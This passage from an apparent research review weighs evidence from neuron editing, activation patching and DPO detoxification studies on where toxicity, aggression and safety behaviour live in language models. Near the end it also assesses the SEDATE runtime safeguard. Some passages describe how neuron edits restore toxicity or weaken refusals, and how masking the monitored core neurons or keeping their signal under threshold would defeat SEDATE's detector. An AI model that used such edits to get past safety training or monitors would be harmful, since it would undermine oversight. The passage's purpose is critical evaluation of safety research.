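Wang and Veitch (2025) test this inference most directly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They started from an earlier result in which researchers made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). Those researchers chose the heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones.

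Wang and Veitch first repeated the original edit, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output. The edit worked much better at the 16 chosen heads than at 16 random sets of the same size, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. This comparison is a convincing control by the standards of the previous section.

They then replaced the fixed vector with an edit trained to make the answers as truthful as possible. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training without any restriction on location. At the random heads, it often worked equally well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the unrestricted training, although none of the five was good at separating true answers from false ones.

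The first control was misleading because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the vectors added to them. A head whose output hardly differs between true and false answers gets a poor vector, so it looks useless even if a better vector would make it effective. Forced activation has the same flaw. If a neuron was selected for responding differently to aggressive text, fixing it at its average activation on such text will usually change its activation a lot. For a random neuron, that average is probably close to its usual activation, so the edit changes little. Even a layer-matched random control would then favour the selected neurons. A fairer control would give the random neurons an edit of the same size, or the best edit that training can find for them.

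Each trained edit wrote only to its target heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit to a random head could use information from the others. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage over random ones on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch therefore show that successfully editing these heads is very weak evidence that they contribute to truthfulness, but they don't rule out that they do.

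Knowing where a behaviour is produced also does not show that an edit there will succeed. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied errors in which a model writes a minus sign instead of a plus, or the reverse, in the middle of a calculation. Across five models and two kinds of problem, between 70% and 100% of these errors formed in the last quarter of the layers, a fairly loose location. Subtracting a "minus" direction there changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs in new problems. Phi-4, the model with the clearest location, was the hardest to change, with about 4% of its wrong minus signs changed on both kinds of problem.

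Agarwal and colleagues also applied the edit to correct answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, on one kind of problem, it made 131 of 138 correct minus signs wrong, but none of 72 correct plus signs. The edit removed minus signs whether they were right or wrong. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only the mistakes, they would have reported a mechanism for mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested only hostile questions, so their results don't show whether their edit also changes answers to other questions.

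### Self-repair

The problem illustrated by neuron B in the small network also arises in practice. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer's contribution at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer had been adding to the score of the model's top answer, and how much that score fell without it.

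Removing an attention layer often lowered the top answer's score by much less than the layer had been contributing. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally push that score down, pushed it down less. For middle layers, these two changes together made up about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that had been adding 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so the model hadn't learned to compensate for missing parts that way.

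Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar response even when nothing is removed. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one has just added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly, so a model may partly cancel forced activation as well as make up for masking. Phi's score hardly moved after Lee and colleagues' edits, but this pattern probably isn't the reason, because Phi belongs to one of the two families without it.

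A null result from masking therefore doesn't prove that the masked neurons are irrelevant. But the compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured was usually incomplete, so it doesn't explain a rise like the one in Qwen's aggression. Compensation can also be detected. If other neurons take over, their contributions should grow after the edit, and masking them too should produce the missing effect. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, so compensation for sets of individual neurons could be much larger or smaller.

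### What to put in place of an activation

Masking can also mislead because zero may be an unusual value for the neuron. If a neuron averages 1.0 on ordinary text and 1.4 on hostile text, setting it to zero on hostile text changes it by 1.4 on average, but only 0.4 of that is related to hostility. Later layers were trained with this neuron near 1, so their response to its absence may reveal little about its normal role.

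Researchers can avoid this by putting in the neuron's average, or the value it had on some other text:

| Replacement | What the edit removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the neuron adds | Can put the model in a state it never met in training |
| Average over many texts | Variation from one text to another | Keeps any effect the neuron has on every text |
| Value from a random text | The link to the current text | Results vary from draw to draw |

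An average can be unrealistic too. If a neuron is always at either 0 or 2, its average of 1 never occurs. A value from another text is realistic for that neuron, but if a researcher replaces the values of thousands of neurons at once, the combination may be unrealistic. McGrath and colleagues replaced activations with those from 15 other prompts and found large differences between them, so a single replacement would have been unreliable. Self-repair still appeared with these more realistic values, so it isn't just a reaction to zeros.

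The same choice between zero and an average value arises when removing a direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies a direction that represents the language of a text, and removes it by setting each internal state to the average position along that direction instead of to zero. It also compares the effect of adding to the direction with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length.

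How much this matters for Lee and colleagues depends on how often the edited neurons fire. A neuron that rarely fires is usually close to zero, and AAPE tends to select such neurons. But many of them would normally fire on hostile requests, so setting thousands to zero there puts the model in a less ordinary state. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average on neutral text would be a less disruptive test of whether the neurons are necessary.

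### Several accounts can pass the same tests

Even perfect experiments may produce results that fit more than one explanation of a network. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data can't determine its value, and the term also applies to these explanations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of this network that could each compute XOR alone. Each part had an average of 535.8 interpretations, meaning ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons that matched their activations. That gives about 45,500 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible.

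They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR and searching the network for each. They found both, in 159 versions that all passed the intervention tests perfectly. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of accounts of the first kind from 38 to 910,000.

It seems unwise to assume that the first explanation of a language model's behaviour to pass the tests is the only one that would. Larger networks had more explanations, and nobody can search a language model completely. There may still be fewer explanations for a language model than for the small networks, because it can be tested on endless prompts, while XOR has only four possible inputs. Training the small networks on several tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks.

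*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the problem in experiments like masking to redundancy, which it calls overdetermination. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because two explanations may be equally simple. The paper mainly recommends more varied and more targeted interventions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that the mathematics of identifiability could show whether different methods should find equivalent features.

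Qwen's aggressive answers are an example. Testing the model with polite requests for harmful help might show whether the masked neurons support refusal or make friendly text more likely, but masking 6% of neurons instead of 5% won't.

### When a reliable lever is enough

One could reply that an engineer doesn't need to know where a behaviour comes from, because an edit that reliably changes what the model does is useful even if many other edits would work too. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and suggest that an explanation might only need to support prediction and control.

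The reply is good enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to show that an open model's refusals are easy to break, or to produce hostile text for testing a filter, needs only one edit that works. Training only a located part of a model can also save effort. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), training 3.3 million parameters in selected layers of a Qwen model corrected an agent's failures almost as well as training 15 million, with a score of 0.225 against 0.205 (lower is better). But the study's two rules for predicting which model families would benefit from localised training both failed when tested.

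An edit has to be tested before anyone can rely on it. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared ways to predict whether an edit would change its target without affecting anything else. Information about location added little to the predictions. The best predictor was the model's response to a small dose of the edit, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.83 in three models.

A successful edit does not show what remains in the model. If masking some neurons stops hostile answers on a test, a backup mechanism could still produce them on other prompts or after further training. The edited neurons may also be poor detectors of hostility, because a neuron can produce hostility when someone activates it, yet be inactive during every hostile reply the unedited model writes. Even the purely practical claim that an edit works needs a control and an estimate of uncertainty, as *The Dead Salmons of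 AI Interpretability* argues, because an edit can look useful by chance.

### What editing part of a mechanism shows

Almost every edit in this field changes only a fraction of whatever produces the behaviour. The size of the effect equals that fraction's share of the behaviour only if contributions are additive. Without that assumption, if masking 1% of neurons removes 40% of aggressive answers, it does not follow that the other 99% produce the remaining 60%.

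In the small network, masking either A or B alone removes 0% of the hostility, and masking both removes 100%. Halving A has no effect, because B alone is enough to produce the full output. Halving both leaves the output at 0.75, not 0.5. If the output instead required both neurons, masking either would remove 100%, and the two "shares" would add up to 200%.

Real models show the same variety. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) traced how a model updates an internal record in two similar tasks. In one, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect. In the other, cutting any single component removed at most 24%, and cutting a route of four connections removed 68.7%. Agarwal and colleagues found that removing the sign direction from one layer usually did almost nothing, while removing it from five layers together had a large effect in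 some models. Nobody could have distinguished those models from ones where the layers didn't matter by looking only at the single-layer results.

Counting answers also distorts the result, because an answer changes only when another option takes the lead. In Phi-4, the wrong sign typically led the right one by 17.8 points. Replacing the outputs of the 15 most important layers with averages changed the lead by 1.34 points, or about 8%, far too little to change the typical answer. But if a model prefers refusing to complying by only half a point, neurons that contribute 0.6 points can change the answer, even if thousands of others contribute far more. The 27 aggressive answers from Qwen may therefore show how close it was to complying with those requests, rather than how much the edited neurons normally contribute.

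A partial edit can still show that some neurons are able to affect a behaviour in a particular model and on particular prompts. It can't show how the unedited neurons work, especially when a selection rule picked the edited ones for being unusual. To learn about the rest, researchers need to edit other sets of the same size, combinations of sets that have no effect when edited separately, and everything outside the selected set. Masking everything outside the set would break most language models. Copying activations from another version of the same model is less disruptive, because each replacement is a value that a working model produced.

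## Comparing models before and after safety training

Safety training leaves researchers with two versions of a model, one of which writes less toxic text, and they can copy activations from one version into the other. This form of activation patching has four steps:

1. Measure the toxicity of the original model's output.
2. Train the model to be less toxic and measure again.
3. Choose some neurons and run the original model with those neurons set to their values in the trained model.
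4. Compare the drop in toxicity from this patch with the drop from training.

share reproduced = (original toxicity − patched toxicity) ÷ (original toxicity − trained toxicity)

Masking tests whether neurons can affect toxicity at all, while this design measures how much of a real reduction the chosen neurons can reproduce.

The main studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference to limit how much the trained model changes.

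### The claim that DPO quietens a few toxic neurons

In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues used DPO to lower GPT-2-medium's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. (Andrew Lee is not Jaewook Lee, first author on the central study of aggression neurons.)

The training barely changed the model's weights, which all had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. The neurons whose vectors best matched the toxicity probe kept those vectors but became less active. Andrew Lee and colleagues attributed this to tiny changes in many neurons in earlier layers, which add up to a shift in the residual stream so that it no longer matches the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. Even this early account therefore describes a partly distributed mechanism, in which changes to many neurons make a few others less active.

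Multiplying the input pattern kᵢ by ten in just seven toxic neurons of the DPO-trained model raised toxicity to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and hardly changed perplexity. DPO had clearly left the model able to write toxic text. But multiplying kᵢ by ten is much cruder than restoring the neurons' original activations, so the test doesn't show that DPO made the model less toxic by quietening these neurons.

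### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, ran the more direct test. They applied DPO to four models and scored the output on the same 1,199 prompts with Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They then selected the 256 neurons in each model whose vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe and, in the original model, set those neurons to their average activations after DPO. They later did the same with four much larger groups, which together contain about half of each model's neurons.

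| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 neurons patched | Share reproduced | Four groups patched | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 94% |

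For Llama, the 256 neurons reproduce 3.1% of DPO's effect. The average score drops by 0.008 (from 0.496 to 0.488), compared with 0.255 (from 0.496 to 0.241) under DPO. The smaller drop is equivalent to about ten of the 1,199 outputs going from a score of 1 to 0, and DPO's drop is equivalent to about 306 outputs doing so.

Yang and colleagues give no margins of error and didn't patch random sets of 256 neurons for comparison, so the true effect in Llama and Gemma could be zero. An effect of zero would strengthen their conclusion that toxic neurons aren't enough to explain DPO.

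The 256 toxic neurons account for only a small part of what DPO does, but they still have far more influence than their number would suggest. They make up 0.26% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 0.06% in Mistral, so their shares of the effect are roughly 90 and 300 times what they would be if every neuron contributed equally. Even in Gemma, the ratio is above 20.

GPT-2, the only model Andrew Lee and colleagues studied, is also the most favourable of the four for the original claim. In a second test, Yang and colleagues patched only neurons with at least one toxic word among the ten words their vectors promote most. GPT-2 had 59 of these neurons, and patching them reproduced 19.7% of the effect. The other models had between three and 14 each, and patching them reproduced at most 2%.

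The share also depends on the measure. A workshop version of the work, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, attributed 4.9% of the reduction to the toxic neurons, measuring the reduction by how far activations moved along the probe rather than by the toxicity of the text.

All of these patches copy activations from the trained model into the original. The reverse patch, which would put the original model's activations for the 256 neurons into the trained model, might have a larger effect. If lowering these neurons' activations only matters once other neurons have also changed, patching them alone into the original model will make them look unimportant.

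### Four groups of neurons and two opposing halves

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to toxicity fell during DPO:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · w

Here w is the toxicity probe, scaled to length 1. A positive Δᵢ means neuron i pushes the residual stream less towards toxicity than it did before. Δᵢ was positive for 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and negative for the rest.

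Yang and colleagues divided the neurons with a positive Δᵢ into four groups. In the examples below, vᵢ · w is 0.5 for vectors that point towards toxicity and −0.5 for those that point away. The contribution to toxicity falls by 0.05 in each example.

| Neuron's vector | Activation before DPO | Example of the change | Share of these neurons in Llama | Share in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | 0.4 to 0.3 | 25.4% | 6.9% |
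| Towards toxicity | Negative | −0.1 to −0.2 | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | 0.3 to 0.4 | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | −0.2 to −0.1 | 25.5% | 50.9% |

The original explanation covers only the first row. In Llama, that row contains about 61,000 neurons, but patching all of them reduced toxicity no more than patching the 256 most toxic-aligned ones.

Yang and colleagues report that activations fell in the two groups of neurons aligned with toxicity and rose in the two aligned against it. This follows from the neurons' reduced contribution to toxicity, because DPO hardly changed their vectors. A neuron whose vector still points towards toxicity can contribute less to it only if its activation falls.

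#### Whether the four groups match DPO

Yang and colleagues write that patching all four groups either beats DPO or closely matches it. Patching beats DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and comes close in Gemma, but in Llama it leaves about 15% of DPO's toxicity reduction unexplained. The Mistral figure is uncertain because the paper gives two toxicity scores for the model after DPO, 0.191 and 0.221. Using the second would raise the reduction from patching from 117% to 129% of DPO's.

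A share above 100% is possible because the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted towards more toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in all four models, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2 and from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama.

The patches may fall short of DPO in Llama and Gemma partly because of side effects of training. DPO roughly doubled Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text and raised Gemma's by about 70%, compared with 7% in GPT-2 and 28% in Mistral, while the patches left perplexity almost unchanged. Some of the drop in toxicity after DPO in Llama and Gemma might therefore come from general disruption that the patches don't reproduce, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

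#### The effects do not add up

In Gemma, patching the four groups lowered toxicity by 0.228, and patching the opposing neurons raised it by 0.198. If these effects were additive, patching both sets would lower toxicity by 0.030, but DPO lowered it by 0.243. Yang and colleagues don't report patching every neuron at once, a test that would show whether the feed-forward activations can reproduce DPO's whole effect.

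Llama's results also suggest that the groups interact. Its four groups are about the same size and contribute similar amounts to the change along the probe, but when Yang and colleagues patched them one after another, toxicity fell by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and then 0.113. The last group may matter most, or any group might have a large effect once the other three are patched. Yang and colleagues report only one order, so either explanation is possible.

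A compounding effect is plausible because the models always chose the most likely next token, so many pushes that are each too weak to change that choice could together change the text.

#### How much of the pattern is chance

A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues selected the four groups using the result the groups were meant to explain. If training had moved every neuron's activation at random, about half of the neurons would still contribute less to toxicity than before, and patching only that half would push the model away from toxicity.

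Yang and colleagues describe the real changes as largely random, and the correlation between the change in a neuron's activation and its alignment with the probe was 0.004 or less in every model. A slight imbalance can still matter across hundreds of thousands of neurons, and in Llama about 27,600 more neurons lowered their contribution than raised it. But the success of the four-group patch is weak evidence that DPO works through those particular neurons. A good control would be to train the model on something unrelated, such as recipes, select the neurons with a positive Δᵢ in the same way, and measure how much patching them lowers toxicity.

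Another experiment partly avoids this problem because it uses no activations from the trained model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, lowering those aligned with toxicity and raising those aligned against it. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO had in all four models, so small changes to many neurons can be enough.

A 5% change to half of the neurons had a smaller effect in every model than a 1% change to slightly more neurons, leaving Llama at 0.299 instead of 0.241. If the effects of small changes simply added up, the 5% change should have had the larger effect, so accumulation does not fully explain the results.

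The changes may also be spread out because of DPO rather than because of toxicity itself. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with REPO, a method designed to erase a model's internal representations of toxic text. DPO made small changes across many tokens and layers, while REPO's changes were concentrated in the deeper layers and almost entirely on the toxic tokens. Since different training methods can reduce the same behaviour through either diffuse or localised changes, the pattern of changes doesn't show how localised the behaviour was before training.

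### Why 5% of neurons were enough in another study

Chen and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. They identified about 5% of neurons as "safety neurons" and reported that patching only these restored over 90% of the improvement from safety training.

They first trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then used DPO to make them less harmful. To find safety neurons, they ran the models from before and after DPO on the same text and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed:

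change score = √(average of (activation before − activation after)²)

The researchers selected the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in each model, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. For each token of an answer, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far, copied the activations of the selected neurons into the other model, and used that model to generate the token.

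This study has the control that Yang and colleagues' lacks. Randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer as the safety neurons, had practically no effect, and the effect of sets of 20,000 neurons fell quickly as they were taken from further down the ranking. The selection was also stable, as the sets of safety neurons from five random training seeds overlapped by more than 95%.

The 90% figure is less certain. Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a summary of the version published in 2025, lists results for four models on four sets of harmful prompts. When the patch was applied to the model trained on ordinary conversations, the share restored ranged from 68% to 101% and exceeded 90% in only three of the 16 cases. Even 68% is a large effect for so few neurons, and much larger than the effect of the 256 neurons in any of Yang and colleagues' models.

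The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Yang and colleagues, 256 neurons | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Toxic continuations of a text | Harmful answers to requests |
| Selection | Similarity of the vector to a toxicity probe | Size of the change in activation |
| Set size | 256 | 20,000 |
| Values copied | One average per neuron | A new value for every token |
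| What training could change | The model's weights | One multiplier per feed-forward neuron |

The simplest difference between the studies is how many neurons they patched. Chen and colleagues patched 78 times as many, so their finding that 5% of neurons is enough is compatible with the finding that 256 neurons are not. The four groups contain about half of all neurons, but nobody has shown that a patch needs that many. Patching only the 20,000 most changed neurons in Yang and colleagues' models might reproduce most of the effect.

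The selection rules also find different kinds of neuron. Selecting neurons by their similarity to a probe finds those that promote toxic words. Among the top safety neurons in Llama 2, Chen and colleagues found vectors that promote conjunctions, closing brackets and words for food, but none that promote words related to safety. A search for toxic vectors would have missed these neurons. Both studies therefore suggest that much of the effect of training comes through neurons with no obvious connection to the behaviour.

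The training method probably makes the effect look more concentrated than it would after ordinary training. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which kept the original weights fixed and learned a multiplier for each feed-forward neuron's activation. These multipliers amounted to only 0.005% of the model's parameters. Every improvement in safety had to start in the feed-forward neurons, because training could change nothing else. Ordinary training can also change the attention layers, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how this would affect their results.

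Safety neurons are also not specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues trained models to be helpful instead of harmless, about 15,000 of the neurons they identified were the same as the safety neurons. Copying the helpful model's activations into these shared neurons made the safety-trained model more helpful but less safe. The overlap with neurons for reasoning was much lower, so the method doesn't simply find the same neurons after every kind of training. But a neuron can change a lot during training without being dedicated to the purpose of that training.

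Researchers can also apply this design to much larger units. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps the hidden states of one layer at a time between a base model and a tuned one, then measures how much more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one. A layer's hidden states carry the results of all earlier layers, so a large effect at layer 20 may come from changes that training made at layer 5. Swapping whole layers can show where the information needed for better answers is present, but is less suited to finding which neurons produce it.

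### From toxicity to aggression

Neurons can have an obvious connection to a behaviour and still explain little of how training changes it. In Llama, the 256 neurons whose vectors best matched toxicity reproduced about 3% of DPO's effect. Neurons that fire mostly on aggressive text might explain no more, because such firing is even less direct evidence of what a neuron contributes to the output.

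The 3% figure itself doesn't apply to the much larger sets of neurons that Jaewook Lee and colleagues edited. In Llama-3.1-8B, their edits across all layers changed at least 18 times as many neurons as Yang and colleagues' 256. These sets are closer in size to the 20,000 safety neurons, so they might well be large enough to have a major effect on behaviour.

The studies also measured different behaviours. Yang and colleagues studied models that simply continue a text, and scored 20 tokens of output with Detoxify, a classifier trained on toxic comments. Jaewook Lee and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on hostile requests. Detoxify would probably give a polite plan for revenge a low score, and a model without safety training has little trained refusal that an edit could damage. Chen and colleagues' experiments are a better comparison in this respect because they tested answers to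 harmful requests.

The layers involved in the same behaviour may differ between models. Beniwal and Singh found the strongest differences in activation between toxic and neutral text in feed-forward layers 1 to 5 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas their gradient method identified later layers in Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that toxicity is difficult to localise precisely. Yang and colleagues found that most of the reduction along their probe occurred in later layers, but they trained the probe on the last layer, which may have exaggerated the later layers' share.

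Comparing a model before and after safety training also gives limited evidence about where aggression comes from. It locates the changes that made the model less toxic, but these may not be in the parts that produced the toxic text. Andrew Lee and colleagues reduced GPT-2's toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 before any safety training by subtracting a single toxic neuron's vector from the residual stream. Subtracting the vector was therefore an effective way to reduce toxicity, whether or not DPO also used it.

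Jaewook Lee and colleagues could have used this design, because Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 were each released in base and instruction-tuned versions. One could copy the selected neurons' activations from the instruction-tuned Qwen into its base version, token by token, and count the aggressive answers. If the selected neurons support refusal, the base model should start to decline hostile requests, and copying the activations of layer-matched random neurons should have a much smaller effect. If the selected neurons produce aggression, copying their activations from the base model into the instruction-tuned model should make its answers more hostile in tone, not just more compliant.

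## Using neuron edits as a safeguard

Researchers are using aggression neurons to make models safer, even though it is still uncertain what these neurons do. Basu and colleagues built a safeguard called SEDATE (Selective Detection and Targeted Editing). It monitors a set of neurons while a model generates text, and edits the model's activations only when those neurons become unusually active.

### How SEDATE works

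Most of the work happens once for each model, before anyone uses it:

1. **Collect texts.** The aggressive corpus consists of hazardous questions from a dataset called TechHazardQA, and a language model wrote the non-aggressive corpus. Basu and colleagues translated both from English into French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. They kept the 3,745 aggressive and 4,577 non-aggressive texts that still closely matched the original after translation back into English.
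2. **Select neurons.** In each language, they selected the neurons with the lowest AAPE among those that fire more often on aggressive text.
3. **Intersect the sets.** The core set contains only the neurons that they selected in all seven languages.
4. **Calculate steering vectors.** For each layer with a core neuron, they subtracted the average residual stream on aggressive text from the average on non-aggressive text, then scaled the result to length 1.
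5. **Set a threshold.** The monitored signal is the average activation of the core neurons, with negative values counted as zero. The threshold is the 99th percentile of this signal on a separate set of non-aggressive texts.

SEDATE reads the signal at every token as the model writes. If the signal is below the threshold, nothing changes. If it is above, SEDATE damps the core neurons, adds a small multiple of the steering vector to the residual stream in each layer that contains them, and recomputes the token. If the signal stays above the threshold for too many tokens in a row, SEDATE replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

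Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the limit is three tokens. With signals of 0.06, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.08, SEDATE edits the second and third tokens and then resets its count. Four signals in a row above 0.10 would trigger the refusal.

An attacker can't change the refusal's wording but can stop it from appearing, although Basu and colleagues describe the refusal as a safety floor that no neuron-level attack can bypass. Masking the core neurons would set the signal to zero, so SEDATE would never act. Lee and colleagues used masking as one of their two edits to make models more aggressive. Harmful text would also get through if it didn't activate the core neurons, or if its signal dropped below the threshold often enough to restart the count.

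### Large gains in some models and small ones in others

Basu and colleagues tested SEDATE on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and on Aya Expanse, a multilingual instruction-tuned model. The models answered questions from TechHazardQA, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. To check for side effects, the researchers also gave the models ordinary tasks, such as summarising news articles. They scored the summaries out of 100 by their overlap with a reference summary.

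| Model | Change in unsafe answers, English (points) | Change in unsafe answers, Japanese (points) | News-summary score before | Change in news-summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −50.7 | −30.9 | 22.8 | −1.41 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −1.1 | −14.6 | 24.7 | −4.42 |
| Mistral, base | −56.1 | −36.9 | 22.0 | −1.55 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | −40.1 | −28.1 | 23.7 | −3.85 |
| Qwen, base | −32.3 | −26.4 | 24.0 | −0.04 |
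| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −4.0 | −5.3 | 23.8 | −0.07 |
| Aya, instruction-tuned | −3.9 | −10.5 | 29.8 | −5.24 |

The paper gives the changes in unsafe answers but not the rates before and after. The 1-point fall in instruction-tuned Llama could mean that the model already gave almost no unsafe answers, or that SEDATE missed most of them. The first is more likely, because safety training already makes such models decline many harmful requests. Instruction-tuned Mistral had more room to improve, which fits its high compliance rate in Shahani and Scheutz's tests.

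In English, neuron editing looks like a poor tradeoff for instruction-tuned Llama and Aya. Unsafe answers fell by 1 point for Llama and 4 points for Aya, while the score for news summaries fell by about 18% of its original value in both models.

Basu and colleagues also tested SEDATE, with the same neurons and steering vectors, on four sets of harmful questions and four languages (Arabic, Korean, Portuguese and Russian) that they hadn't used to find them. SEDATE improved safety on these too, so the gains can't come only from fitting TechHazardQA.

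The size of these further gains is uncertain because of how the researchers measured them. They used a model to score each answer, with higher scores for more harmful content, and divided the score by the answer's length. Safe answers can have negative scores, so this calculation favours short refusals such as SEDATE's, which is fixed and one or two sentences long. For example, a 16-token refusal with a score of −8 gets −0.5 per token, while a harmless 160-token answer with the same score gets only −0.05.

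People also compared SEDATE with a simpler safeguard, a prompt asking the model to be responsible. They judged 70 pairs of answers, ten in each language, without knowing which method had produced each answer. SEDATE's answer was at least as safe in 76% of pairs and at least as coherent in 66% (both figures include ties). With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the safety figure runs from 65% to 84%. In Italian, the prompt gave the more coherent answer in six of the ten pairs. All of the answers came from base Llama, which has not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt is a weak baseline.

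In a much larger comparison judged by Gemini 3.6 Flash, SEDATE won 65% of the time, tied 22% and lost 14%. But the printed instructions identified which answer came from SEDATE and which from the baseline. This could have biased the judge, so the human comparison is more trustworthy, even though it is small.

### Which part of SEDATE does the work

SEDATE combines damping, steering and a fixed refusal, and Basu and colleagues don't report results for each part alone. They also didn't test a random set of neurons in place of the core set. The fall in unsafe answers therefore shows that the combination works, but not that the core neurons produce aggressive text.

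Steering could account for much of the effect without any contribution from the selected neurons. Each layer's steering vector is computed from the average residual stream on the two corpora, so a random set of neurons in the same layers would give identical vectors. If the core set has at least one neuron in every layer, SEDATE's steering is ordinary whole-model steering that a detector switches on and off.

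The fixed refusal could also account for much of SEDATE's effect. SEDATE reads the signal before it edits each token, so if a harmful request keeps the core neurons active throughout the answer, the refusal will appear even when the edits have made the text harmless. Basu and colleagues write that damping and steering together produce coherent, non-aggressive text on the same topic, which suggests that the refusal doesn't always replace the answer. They don't say how often it does. If it replaced most of the unsafe answers, SEDATE would mainly be a detector with a prepared reply, which only requires the neurons to respond to hazardous requests.

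SEDATE also reduced the signal's median on aggressive English text in base Mistral from 0.135 to 0.045. The researchers had set the damping to 0.5, which halves the activation of every core neuron, so the median would have fallen to about 0.068 even if nothing else in the model had changed. This halving accounts for three quarters of the fall. The rest may come from steering, or from damped neurons in early layers affecting those in later ones. The lower signal confirms that SEDATE changed the intended neurons, but it is not separate evidence that the model became less likely to write aggressive text.

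The missing tests would take little compute, because SEDATE requires no training. One could run the detector with only the fixed refusal, only steering, and only damping, then repeat the damping test on a layer-matched random set of neurons. If damping the random set worked as well, the core neurons would be useful only for detection.

#### Whether the neurons are shared across languages

Basu and colleagues conclude that aggression depends on a largely shared set of neurons in all seven languages. They define the Jaccard index as their measure of overlap between languages, but don't report its value or the number of neurons in the core set. The number matters because a core set of ten neurons would support very different conclusions from one of several thousand.

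Some overlap beyond chance seems certain, because seven random samples of 1% of Llama's neurons, one for each language, would almost never share a single neuron. But the corpora in the seven languages are translations of the same texts, so a neuron that responds to explosives in every language would enter the core set as easily as one that responds to aggression. The overlap, whatever its size, shows that some neurons respond to the same content in different languages. Showing that this content is aggression would require separate corpora on different subjects.

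### News about violence sets off the detector

The results on news summaries are the best evidence about what the core neurons respond to. Summarising an article is harmless, yet scores fell by more than a point in five of the seven models. Basu and colleagues explain that articles describing violence or crime can activate the aggression neurons. They report drops of up to 7.6 points, but the largest in their table is 5.24, for Aya.

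If this explanation is right, the neurons respond to a topic rather than to an intention to threaten or harm anyone. That would not be surprising, because the researchers chose them for their response to hazardous questions, most of which probably contain no insult or threat.

Basu and colleagues don't compare articles about violence with articles about sport or business, so they can't rule out that news of any kind raises the signal. Long factual passages alone don't seem to raise it, because scores on a different task, answering questions about Wikipedia articles, changed by at most 0.16 points.

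The claim that the neurons track topic fits Qwen less well than it fits Llama, Mistral and Aya. In Qwen's base version, SEDATE cut unsafe answers in English by 32 points and lowered the news score by only 0.04. Qwen's core neurons may respond differently to a request for something dangerous than to a report about it, or its threshold may be high enough that news rarely reaches it.

SEDATE could have caused a drop of this size in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral, and in Aya, by replacing the summaries of only 16% to 18% of articles with its fixed refusal, which would score close to zero.

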